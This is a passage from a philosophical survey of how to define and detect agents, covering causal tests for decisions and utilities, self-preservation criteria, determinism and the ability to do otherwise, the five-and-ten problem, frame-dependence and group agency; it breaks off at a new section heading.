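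*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) puts a similar idea into practice. Its program receives unlabelled measurements from a simulation of several simple controllers. It groups variables that carry information about each other, checks whether each group has a boundary with little leakage, and tries again with fewer groups if the check fails. The program had trouble with variables that seldom changed, and it merged controllers that interacted with each other. It also counted separate solar panels, which all responded to the sun in the same way, as a single agent. Results like this raise the question of how many agents a system contains. According to the post, experimenters who can intervene on the system, as Kenton and colleagues do, could learn more about its causal structure.

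### Is survival an objective?

In Tsiokos's definition, safety acts as an objective. If every history in which the system stays safe for ever has utility 1, and every other history has utility 0, then a state belongs to the viability kernel exactly when some policy has an expected utility of 1 from there. Tsiokos avoids goals and preferences, and observes that an agent with high empowerment may still be "aimless", but the modeller has to decide which states are safe. The agent only needs to be able to achieve an expected utility of 1, which is less demanding than requiring it to maximise.

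Critch rejects the active inference idea that living systems minimise a quantity. He argues that many organisms are satisficers, which look for something good enough, and that they can agree to save energy for other purposes. He also thinks they exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. Yet he calls the preservation of boundaries "a special kind of preference". It is special because anyone can define it using information and causation, without knowing a creature's tastes.

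Self-preservation has an advantage over an arbitrary utility function because the same standard applies to every system, and a system can fail it. The function u_π fits every system because the theorist writes it after seeing the policy. But self-preservation is still a standard for outcomes. It replaces many possible objectives with one, and maximising with doing well enough.

The standard also admits things that don't seem to choose. A rock on a quiet hillside has an inside and a surface, and the rule "stay as you are" predicts its behavior very well for thousands of years. Critch's description of a decision rule doesn't exclude this rule. Requiring that a system would act differently if it had to in order to survive would exclude the rock, but that is the adaptation test again, with survival in place of the cheese.

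Some things that seem to choose would then fail to meet the definition. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns, and dies soon afterwards. It would take another route if the first were blocked, so it adapts its actions to their effects, but those effects do not include its own survival. Counting the salmon's descendants as part of the system would satisfy the definition, but the agent would then be the lineage instead of the fish.

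## In what sense could a deterministic system have chosen otherwise?

Determinism means that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If the world is deterministic, the salmon had only one possible route that morning, even though it would have taken another if something had blocked the first. Anyone who defines agents as things with options therefore has to explain how anything in such a world could have more than one.

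Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics involve real chance, while others add hidden variables that fix every result. But the problem doesn't depend on the answer, because the Game of Life is certainly deterministic, and so is a computer program that uses no random numbers and runs without faults.

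Peter van Inwagen's *consequence argument* is the best-known case for saying that nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sets it out in seven lines. P describes the whole world at a time before people existed, L states the laws of nature, and Q is any true statement about what somebody did. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it. The argument uses two rules. Under rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. Under rule Beta, Nq follows from Np and N(p → q).

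| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| □((P and L) → Q) | Determinism (□ means "necessarily") |
| □(P → (L → Q)) | The same statement, rearranged |
| N(P → (L → Q)) | Rule Alpha |
| NP | Nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| N(L → Q) | Rule Beta |
| NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws |
| NQ | Rule Beta |

Philosophers who resist the conclusion usually reject the fourth line or the sixth. If the walker had left her umbrella at home, they say, the past or the laws would have been slightly different. This doesn't mean she can change either.

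An older reply is that "she could have done otherwise" just means that she would have done otherwise if she had tried. This can be true even if determinism is true, because it is a claim about a situation that never arose. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, objects that this is too weak a condition for freedom. Someone with a deep obsession may be unable to try anything else, yet it can still be true that they would succeed if they tried.

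This is a serious objection to the reply as an account of free will, but less so for a definition of agents. Kenton and colleagues' test also relies on what would happen under other conditions, and an experimenter can create those conditions. The test gives a sensible result for some obsessions, since it doesn't count hand-washing as a decision if the person would go on washing even when it did no good. But it shows only that a system would act differently in different circumstances, and many philosophers require that the agent could have acted differently in the same circumstances.

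### Choosing between open futures

Belnap's stit theory allows for choosing otherwise by letting several histories pass through the same moment. In that theory, the natural reading of "she could have done otherwise" is that she could have refrained, and the deliberative stit implies that anyone who sees to something could have refrained from it. Suppose Ann's choice guarantees A, but A was not already certain. Then A is false on some other history through the same moment. That history belongs to another of Ann's options, which doesn't guarantee A. If she had taken that option, she would have seen to it that she did not see to A, which is how the theory defines refraining.

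In a deterministic world, however, only one history passes through each moment. Whatever happens was already certain, so under the deliberative stit no agent ever sees to anything. Under the Chellas stit, which doesn't require A to have been uncertain, every agent sees to everything that happens, including the weather.

The philosopher Helen Steward accepts that there are no agents in a deterministic world. As List summarises Steward's view, to act is to settle something that was still open, such as whether to have coffee or tea with breakfast. If the Big Bang had already settled it, there would be nothing left for anyone to do. Steward describes agency as a *two-way power*, which an agent can use or not use in the same circumstances. Acid has only a one-way power to dissolve zinc, because it can't fail to dissolve zinc that is dropped into it.

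It is hard to see why indeterminism would give anyone the power to choose otherwise. Suppose a random event in a woman's brain makes her choose coffee over tea. Van Inwagen imagines rewinding the world to just before such a choice and letting it run again many times. She might choose coffee in half of the replays and tea in the other half. Her beliefs, wishes and character are the same each time, so nothing about her explains the difference. Steward would say that the woman settles the matter, not an event in her brain. That may be right, but then a two-way power involves more than there being several possible histories, and a description of those histories doesn't show what else it involves.

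An observer could not use this account to find agents. A decaying atom and a woman choosing a drink may both be unpredictable, but the observer can't tell whether either is truly undetermined or depends on something hidden.

### Two micro-states, one state of mind

List tries to show that people can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. The consequence argument depends on what is physically possible, given every detail of the world's state. List argues that when we ask what a person can do, we should use the less detailed description from our best theories of human behaviour, which includes what she believes and wants and the objects around her, but not the position of every particle.

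Many microscopic states can therefore correspond to the same *agential state*, which is List's term for the state of a person and her surroundings at this coarser level. Suppose a woman is in her kitchen at eight o'clock, and only two microscopic states, p₁ and p₂, fit everything a psychologist could say about her. The laws of physics always turn p₁ into q₁ and p₂ into q₂.

| | Physical state at 8:00 | Agential state at 8:00 | Physical state at 8:05 | Agential state at 8:05 |
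|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | p₁ | Thirsty, likes coffee and tea | q₁ | Drinking coffee |
| History 2 | p₂ | Thirsty, likes coffee and tea | q₂ | Drinking tea |

Neither physical history branches, but the agential states in the two histories are the same until eight o'clock and then diverge. Both drinks are therefore *agentially possible* for her at that time. The histories have to match at this level for the whole of the past, because if they had already differed the day before, there would be no fork at eight. The example shows that determinism at one level is compatible with indeterminism at another.

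List also has to show that the coarser level is the right one. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* compares denying free will because it can't be found in physics to denying unemployment because it can't be found in quantum mechanics. On List's view, we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require. Theories of human behaviour require options, even ones that nobody takes. For example, the diner who orders steak after seeing frogs' legs on the menu never intends to eat them, but a theory that left them out would predict the wrong order.

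*No Easy Compatibilism* replies that if the woman was actually in state p₁, she was always going to have coffee. Tea was possible only in the sense that she might have been in state p₂, so List must let the past vary, as many earlier philosophers did. The paper compares her to someone playing a video game in which two outcomes seem possible. A player who found out that the hidden code already determined the outcome would conclude that they had never had a choice. Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism rules out alternatives at the agential level too.

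List denies that the alternatives merely reflect our ignorance of the details. Indeterminism at the higher level means that the higher-level state doesn't determine what happens next, and knowing more about particles doesn't change that. There may also be no lowest level that determines whether a system is deterministic. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism.

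In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles (2025) supports List on one point, arguing that every claim about what someone can do takes some facts as given, and that taking more facts as given doesn't make the possibility more real. If we took all facts as given, including future ones, only what actually happens would be possible, even if determinism were false.

### Why the coin doesn't choose

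Even if List is right about the woman, the same reasoning applies to a coin. The description "spinning a metre above the table" fits many microscopic states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. A machine that controls the toss finely enough can make the coin land heads every time, but at the level where we normally describe coins, both results are possible.

List agrees that having alternatives is not enough for free will. It also requires intentional agency, which means acting in pursuit of goals, and causal control, which means that the agent's mental states cause the action. The coin has neither. List also distinguishes two kinds of indeterminism. Our theories treat coins and atoms as random, but they treat people as having options, some of which make more sense than others.

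List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, make this last idea more precise by adding an *endorsement function* to the tree of agential histories. For each history up to a given time, the function picks out the continuations that the agent endorses, which may be none, one or several. Their example is Martin Luther, who in 1521 refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. On their account, Luther could have renounced it, but he could not have endorsed doing so. His refusal was therefore neither inevitable nor a random pick. It also follows that free will can't always require the ability to do otherwise with endorsement.

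Requiring endorsement is a good answer to the worry about randomness, but it doesn't help us find agents. List and Rabinowicz leave open what endorsement is, so we could write down an endorsement function for the coin that says it endorses heads. To rule this out, we have to know that the coin has no goals or beliefs. The level of description raises a similar problem, because List takes it from a theory that already treats some things as agents. The options in List's account therefore belong to things we have already identified as agents by their goals.

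List's argument also makes a person's options depend on how hard she is to predict. List concedes that people would not have free will in this sense if psychologists discovered deterministic psychological laws. Knowles finds it implausible that such a discovery would be a disaster for the study of behaviour, since psychologists would simply try to work out the laws. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, we list the flavours on sale and then use his tastes to narrow them down. If only one flavour remains, the prediction has succeeded, and Freddy still has all the options he had before.

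Knowles also doubts that we should ignore all microscopic facts. Whether someone can bend a piece of metal with their teeth depends on whether it is gold, and its atoms determine that. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* similarly uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details affect what an agent can do.

Knowles proposes taking as given everything outside the agent's will, down to the last atom, but not the agent's desires, values and intentions. An action is an option if it is possible given those outside facts. This fits the way economists use menus, and it works even if psychology is deterministic. But being possible in this sense isn't enough to make something the agent's choice. If a chemical reaction in outer space has a fifty-fifty chance of occurring, nothing outside the agent's will settles the result, but the agent doesn't choose it. The proposal also requires us to know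 already where the agent is and which part of it is the will.

### The options a procedure considers

Another approach locates the alternatives in the process that produces the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, explains "could" as a label that a planning procedure gives to actions it can consider and reach. For example, a program that controls the gas grill might predict how well done the meat would be at each of the four knob positions, then turn the knob to the one with the best predicted result. The program is deterministic and will turn the knob to 3, but only because it also predicted what would happen at 0, 1 and 2. Those positions are options in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires neither physical indeterminism nor a coarser description.

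In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher similarly distinguishes two kinds of machine. A *situation-action machine* follows rules about what to do in each situation, while a *choice machine* predicts the results of several actions and picks one according to its goals. A thermostat is a situation-action machine. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is one too, but the complete program is a choice machine because it does search ahead.

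An outside observer who can read the program can look for this. It doesn't matter whether the program ever takes the other options, or whether anyone can predict what it will do. But the observer has to interpret what is inside. A weather program may also run fifty scenarios and report the most likely one, yet it isn't choosing the weather. The grill program differs because its scenarios are about its own possible outputs, and it ranks them by how good their results would be. That ranking is an objective, so this brings back the standard picture of an agent. A different rule for picking among the predicted results, such as taking the first that is good enough, would still have to treat some results as better than others. The definition also excludes animals that respond well to their surroundings without comparing alternatives.

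If the chooser is a computation, its choice may appear in more than one place. *Embedded Agency* describes two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. Each must cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A robot that treats the other's choice as given will defect, because this gains it 1 whatever the other does. But the robots can't choose differently from each other. Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, each robot chooses as if it were setting the output of the program they share. The only possible results are then 2 each or 1 each, so both cooperate. Wei Dai's earlier *updateless decision theory* also treats the copies' choices as linked, and under it the agent chooses a whole policy as if it had not yet observed anything.

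On this view, "the robot could have defected" means that the program could have had a different output. But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, just as 7 + 5 has only one answer. To compare its options, the robot must work out what would follow if its program gave an output that it logically cannot give.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* shows how this can go wrong in a very simple case. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Let A be the agent's program, which returns 5 or 10. The universe is another program, U, which returns whatever A returns. A knows the source code of both and proceeds as follows:

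1. Search for a long time for a proof of some statement of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x is greater than y.
2. If the search finds one, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

This looks safe, since taking 10 really is better. Yet if the search is long enough, A always returns 5. The reason involves the following statement, S:

> If A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0.

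Suppose S has a proof. A will find it and return 5. U then returns 5 too, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't return 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S is provable, S is true.

A can go through this reasoning itself. *Löb's theorem* states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S:

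$$\Box(\Box S \rightarrow S) \rightarrow \Box S$$

Here □ means "it is provable that". So S has a proof, and A finds it and takes the five dollars. A has made no logical mistake, and thinking longer would not help.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't avoid the difficulty. To find the expected utility of taking the ten, an agent would normally divide by the probability that it takes the ten, which is zero if it knows that it won't. Even if it leaves some room for doubt, it may misjudge the action it doesn't expect to take. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it assumes that if it went right, its circuits would be damaged and the result would be disastrous. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it tries every action and learns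 what happens, but this works only if it plays similar games often enough.

The cosmic ray also shows why List's account needs more than the possibility of different actions. The same agential state can correspond to one microscopic state in which a ray is about to hit the circuits and another in which no ray is coming. Going right is then possible at the agential level, but only as a malfunction. List's condition of causal control would exclude this case, because no intention of the agent would cause it to go right.

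The five-and-ten problem is easy for an observer outside the system, who can replace A with a program that always returns 10, run U, and see that U returns 10. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of intervention. The problem becomes harder if U contains a second copy of A, because the observer must then decide whether to replace both. But the observer never has to reason from a contradiction, as A does when it considers an action that it can prove it won't take. The five-and-ten problem is therefore more of an obstacle to explaining how an agent should deliberate than to recognising an agent.

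### Starting from the chooser

The *critical agentialism* of Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with an agent that can observe, think and act, and asks what it could find out about the world by testing its beliefs. This reverses the usual order of explanation. Decision theorists generally define agents by how they weigh consequences, and rely on physics to determine what those consequences are.

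An agent can make the belief "I will have coffee" false by having tea, so that belief can't be a law that binds the agent. The same goes for "I will do whatever this program says", if the agent can run the program first and then do something else. But the agent can't make "if I strike this match, it will light" false just by deciding to. It has to strike the match and see. On Taylor's account, causal claims are claims that an agent could test by acting, and physical laws are an extension of them. For example, an agent can test a law of gravity by dropping an object from any height it chooses and checking a camera's record of the fall.

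The agent may also suspect that it is running on a certain computer. It can test this by comparing the computer's recorded inputs and outputs with its own observations and actions. If the two ever differ, the suspicion was wrong. The suspicion doesn't threaten the agent's choice, because the agent can't find out what the computer will do next in time to do the opposite. By the time it has simulated the computer up to a given moment, that moment has passed. A much faster machine could try to tell the agent its next action. But the announcement would then be one of the agent's observations, and if the agent is determined to do the opposite of whatever it hears, no prediction the machine announces will be true. Taylor concludes that choice and determinism are compatible because of what an agent can't know before it acts.

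Critics reply that this refutes only a very strong form of determinism, in which the agent knows the function that determines its action. Ordinary determinism doesn't require anyone to know that function, and only the universe may be able to compute it in time. The critics also doubt that truth depends on a point of view just because someone has to carry out the tests. Their first reply is correct, but it doesn't refute Taylor, who is explaining why a deterministic agent still has to treat its own next action as open.

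Taylor contrasts this inside view with Drescher's outside view, in which something chooses if its actions make sense as means to a goal and its internal workings take account of that connection. An observer can apply Drescher's criterion to a machine, but it requires a goal. Taylor's account doesn't, though it assumes that whoever is doing the testing is an agent. Taylor calls the view "near-solipsistic" so far because it doesn't yet define what it would mean for other agents to exist. Until it does, an agent can use such tests to learn how a stranger responds to being pushed or spoken to, as it can learn how a match responds to being struck, but not whether the stranger chooses.

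## Does the description decide what counts as an agent, and how many there are?

Anyone who studies an agent from outside has to decide where the agent ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. If she is feeling her way along a dark corridor with it, the stick works like part of her hand, but if she is carving it, it is part of her surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use this example to argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making certain choices about how to describe it. They call a set of such choices a *reference frame*.

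They start from a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent is an individual that is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that every part of this definition depends on a choice.

Treating something as an individual requires choosing a boundary. Besides the stick, Abel and colleagues mention a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. One could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Nan Jiang has shown that this choice can change which policy is optimal.

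Finding the source of an action requires choosing a causal model. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy that moves the wall comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird supplies the energy to flap its own wings. Kenton and colleagues' causal test makes this kind of distinction precise, but its results depend on which variables the model includes.

Attributing goals to things requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If we dismiss these goals because they don't help explain anything, we are using explanatory usefulness as the principle.

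Finally, we have to choose which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A frozen program that reads a gauge, for example, adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule that produces the output has to change.

Abel and colleagues present these arguments as philosophical and give no formal proof. The arguments show that one always needs a frame, but not that the choice of frame always matters. On the source of action, for example, they claim only that two plausible models disagree in some cases. In almost any sensible frame, a person would count as an agent and a rock would not.

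They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to choose one. A passenger on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and is at rest relative to the seat. Speed depends on the frame, but it is still a physical quantity, and we can convert one figure into the other using a known rule. Agency might be similar if we could explain why different frames give different answers.

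### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which we can. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer from the blueprint, and its readings are correct or not. Three modellers apply the causal test to this process, but they include different variables:

| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
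| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people started to measure temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. The first modeller includes the blueprint and therefore finds that it responds to what makes a reading correct. The second leaves it out and finds that the thermometer responds instead. These results don't conflict, because the mechanism of the thermometer means something different in each model. In the first model it is how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same, while in the second it is what kind of thermometer gets made, which changes.

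In general, if a modeller leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the test labels those effects as decisions, and if a modeller leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, the test labels those causes as utilities. A fourth modeller who included only the thermometer would find no agents, because the model would contain nothing for the thermometer to respond to.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility "is frame-dependent". They suggest some rules for choosing variables, such as that it should be clear how to measure and change each one, and that no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. These rules narrow the choice but don't settle it, because all the models in the table can satisfy them. The modellers could still agree about everything that would happen in any experiment. They disagree only about labels,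 and someone who knew which variables each had included could predict the disagreement.

### A condition inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of a property of the system. They also distrust definitions based on behaviour, since two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. They propose a condition that any agent must meet, based on how a system turns its input $I$ into its response $R$. It distinguishes three classes of system, where ε is random noise:

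$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Class I:} \quad & R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t) \\
\text{Class II:} \quad & R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t) \\
\text{Class III:} \quad & R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)
\end{aligned}$$

A Class I system only scales its input, so you could work out the input from the response, apart from the noise. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly and may have a memory, but it always follows the same rule $\mathcal{T}$. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes depending on the system's past responses. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

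They simulated a device of each class. The Class II device is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. The Class III device is a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts how strongly it responds to its input. They fed each device a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the strength of its response in overlapping windows of about four seconds. The plain memristor's response settled at a constant strength, but the adaptive one's rose markedly as the signal sped up.

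The classes are hard to apply to Kagan and colleagues' own examples. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device. Their definition excludes such a thermostat from Class I, because nobody can work out a room's temperature from whether the heating is on. The thermostat in their simulation does fit Class I, but only because it switches between two settings according to a clock, whatever its input.

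A deeper problem with the line between Class II and Class III is that whether a system belongs to Class III depends on which of its changing quantities we count as memory and which as part of the rule. Abel and colleagues argued this about adaptation. The memristor's resistance changes with its history, so it responds differently to the same voltage at different times. Kagan and colleagues count this as memory, not as a change of rule, because the equations for the resistance stay the same. But the equations that adjust the adaptive memristor stay the same too. In the definition of Class III, $\mathcal{G}$ never changes, so we could call $\mathcal{T}_t$ the system's memory and describe the whole system as following one fixed rule.

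Kagan and colleagues' measurements do show a real difference between the two memristors, but it is a difference in speed. The adaptive mechanism works much more slowly than the memristor's own memory, and the researchers had to choose a window that would reveal this. They note that too long a window would average out real changes.

The classification also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, because Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most complex processing it contains. A thermostat alone is not in Class III, but a thermostat together with its engineer is. Nor does the condition depend on what a system's behaviour brings about. A river that deepens its bed changes how it will carry the next flood, so its rule depends on its past responses. This doesn't refute the condition, which is only meant to be necessary, but it does mean that the condition rules out few candidates.

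*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises another objection to letting an observer draw the boundary. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another to do the same for it, and so on without end. This would be a serious problem if drawing the boundary made the system an agent. But the observer may only be choosing how to describe something that already exists, as a geographer does when deciding where a mountain ends. The paper leaves aside how a system could fix its own boundary and looks for what initiates actions inside the system.

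### Some frames predict better

An intermediate view is that people choose frames but some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and see this as a natural development of Dennett's intentional stance. A frame in which a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock predicts nothing that its weight and hardness don't already predict, but treating a chess program as wanting to win helps to predict its moves.

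Making this precise is difficult. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical framework for attributing goals and beliefs to systems, but acknowledges that it doesn't yet capture Dennett's idea that doing so is much more productive for some systems than for others. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) doesn't compare predictions, and instead tests whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Unless one restricts the goals, every system passes this test, because it can be assigned a constant utility function.

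Predictive power also depends on what one wants to predict. Someone who lives with a thermostat can treat it as trying to keep the room at 20°, but an electrician who wants to know why it has failed needs a wiring diagram. Once the purpose is fixed, though, which description works better is a matter of fact.

In physics, one division into agents can stand out regardless of anyone's purpose. In *Causality from the spectrum*, Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026) study quantum processes in which the order of two agents' actions may be indefinite. An "agent" here is just an input paired with an output, so redrawing the inputs and outputs gives different agents. They show that some processes with no definite order acquire one when the agents are redrawn, while others can't be put in order by any division. Large random processes generally have a preferred division, in the sense that it comes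 close to giving a definite order. These agents don't choose anything, so the result tells us little about agency in the usual sense. But it does show that even when a division depends on a frame, some frames can be better than others.

### Is agency a natural kind?

The underlying question in this dispute is whether agency is a *natural kind*, a category that reflects how the world is divided rather than what people care about. Gold is a standard example, because all gold has the same atomic number and this explains its other properties. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want.

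*Agency as a functional kind* argues that agency is a genuine kind, but defines it by what a system does instead of what it is made of. An agent's essential property is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. This is supposed to explain the other properties agents share, as gold's atomic number explains its other properties. The definition includes artificial agents and resembles Drescher's definition of a choice machine.

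The opposing view is that agency is a cluster of traits, such as planning, learning, maintaining oneself and responding to consequences. These traits often occur together in animals, which may be why people have one word for them, but a system can have some without the others. A bacterium maintains itself, presumably without comparing possible futures, and a chess program compares possible futures without maintaining itself. Derek Parfit argued that once we know all the facts about someone's body, memories and character, there may be no further fact about whether they are still the same person. Similarly, once we know which of these traits a system has, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is an agent.

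The proposals for defining agents by their choices fit the cluster view better. They differ on whether thermostats, streams and frozen programs are agents, and no experiment would show which proposal is right, because they don't differ on how those things behave. The concept of an agent can still be useful. Biologists rely on the concept of species even though the boundaries between species are often vague, and many philosophers would call a category a natural kind if a successful science needs it.

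### One agent or two?

People who agree that a system contains agency may still disagree about how many agents it contains. On the standard picture, choices belong to one agent if they serve one utility function. Kenton and colleagues' procedure follows this idea by grouping decisions that respond to the same utility. They show that this goes wrong in an *assistance game*, a model of AI systems that learn what people want. A human and a robot take turns to act and have the same utility, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. The procedure groups all their decisions together and finds only one agent.

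Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might distinguish one agent from two. It requires that an agent's decision rules not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a human who wants tea or coffee can press a red or a blue button, and a robot then brings a drink. The best button to press for tea depends on how the robot interprets the colours, and the best interpretation depends on which button the human presses for tea. Because of this circle, the human and the robot would count as two agents. A woman who presses a button and then makes her own drink doesn't need the colours to signal anything, because she remembers what she wants.

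The condition would also count some people as two agents. If the woman writes herself a note in code and then forgets both what she wanted and how the code works, her earlier and later decisions depend on each other in the same way as the human's and the robot's. Most people would call her one forgetful person, though one could accept that she is two agents with one body.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe a case that supports treating agents as separate even when they have the same utility. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, both get 2 if they both choose 1, and neither gets anything otherwise. If both choose 0, neither can do better by changing alone, so they may stay there forever. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice, so a pair stuck at 0 doesn't behave like one rational agent. The pair would behave like one if each agent assumed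 that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then choose 1. Whether the two form one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

Sharing a utility isn't necessary for acting as one agent either. An *actor-critic* system, a common design in machine learning, has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose there are two actions, and one of them is more likely to lead to a good state:

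| | Chance of the good state | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |

Here the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the other. The actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions swap too and the actor takes action 0. But if the experimenter also holds the critic fixed, the actor still takes action 1. The actor responds only to the critic's predictions, and the critic adjusts them only to make them accurate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities, neither of which is the reward.

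Yet the system as a whole clearly pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model without the critic is also accurate and contains just one agent, which maximises reward. The choice of model matters for safety because someone who checked whether either part had an incentive to influence the world might conclude that the system had none, when it actually steers the world towards states with high rewards.

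### When a group can count as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues explain why the simpler model is legitimate by using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. It requires a translation τ from detailed outcomes to coarse ones, and a translation ω from changes in the detailed model to changes in the coarse one. The coarse model is an abstraction if two routes always lead to the same result. On one route, we make a change y in the detailed model and translate the outcome. On the other, we translate the change and make it in the coarse model:

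$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{change } y\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^* \mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big)$$

$V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the detailed model and the coarse model, respectively. The actor-critic system passes this test because the actor takes the same action as a single reward-maximising agent would, no matter how the experimenter changes the effects of the actions or the rewards of the states.

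Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on agency at higher levels. Suppose every possible change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. If none of a coarse variable's parts has a rule that responds to anything, the variable can't be a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy differs between contexts. For example, describing a pile of bricks as a whole doesn't make it a non-trivial agent.

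The result also requires the coarse description to keep all the detail about what the variable responds to. A frame that leaves some of it out can make a variable appear to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose an alarm always sounds above 30°, but the coarse description records only whether a day is above 20°. The alarm seldom sounds on such days in a mild year and often does in a hot one, so its rule seems to have changed, although the alarm works the same way in both years.

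To measure how far a group acts as one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. The citizens of each country vote on how much it will pollute. Each citizen's utility is

$$a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers then reduced people's taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to predict the results on the assumption that each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the level of pollution before any such change. The errors are averages over 500 new cases, summed over the five countries:

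| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error if countries are agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level with the highest total utility, and payments remove any incentive to lie. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the researchers knew beforehand that the country would exactly match the kind of agent they assumed. Median voting is a more interesting test because the model still predicts well without that guarantee.

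A random dictator is a citizen picked by chance to decide alone for the country. The poor result in this case doesn't clearly show that the country lacks agency, because each dictator chooses rationally but the model can't predict who the dictator will be. The baseline does badly for the same reason. The experiment therefore measures both how unified and how predictable a country is.

The approach also treats as agents some groups that nobody would call agents. For example, two strangers in different cities might each be deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Neither affects the other, and each maximises her own expected utility. If we treat their two decisions as one and give the pair a utility equal to the sum of theirs, the pair maximises this utility however the weather changes in either city. It is therefore a non-trivial agent by Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. They contrast a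 well-organised team with "a random assortment of individuals pursuing independent courses of action", but their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. Replacing maximisation with adaptation wouldn't help, since the pair also changes its behaviour whenever the effects of its actions change.

### Teams without a shared utility

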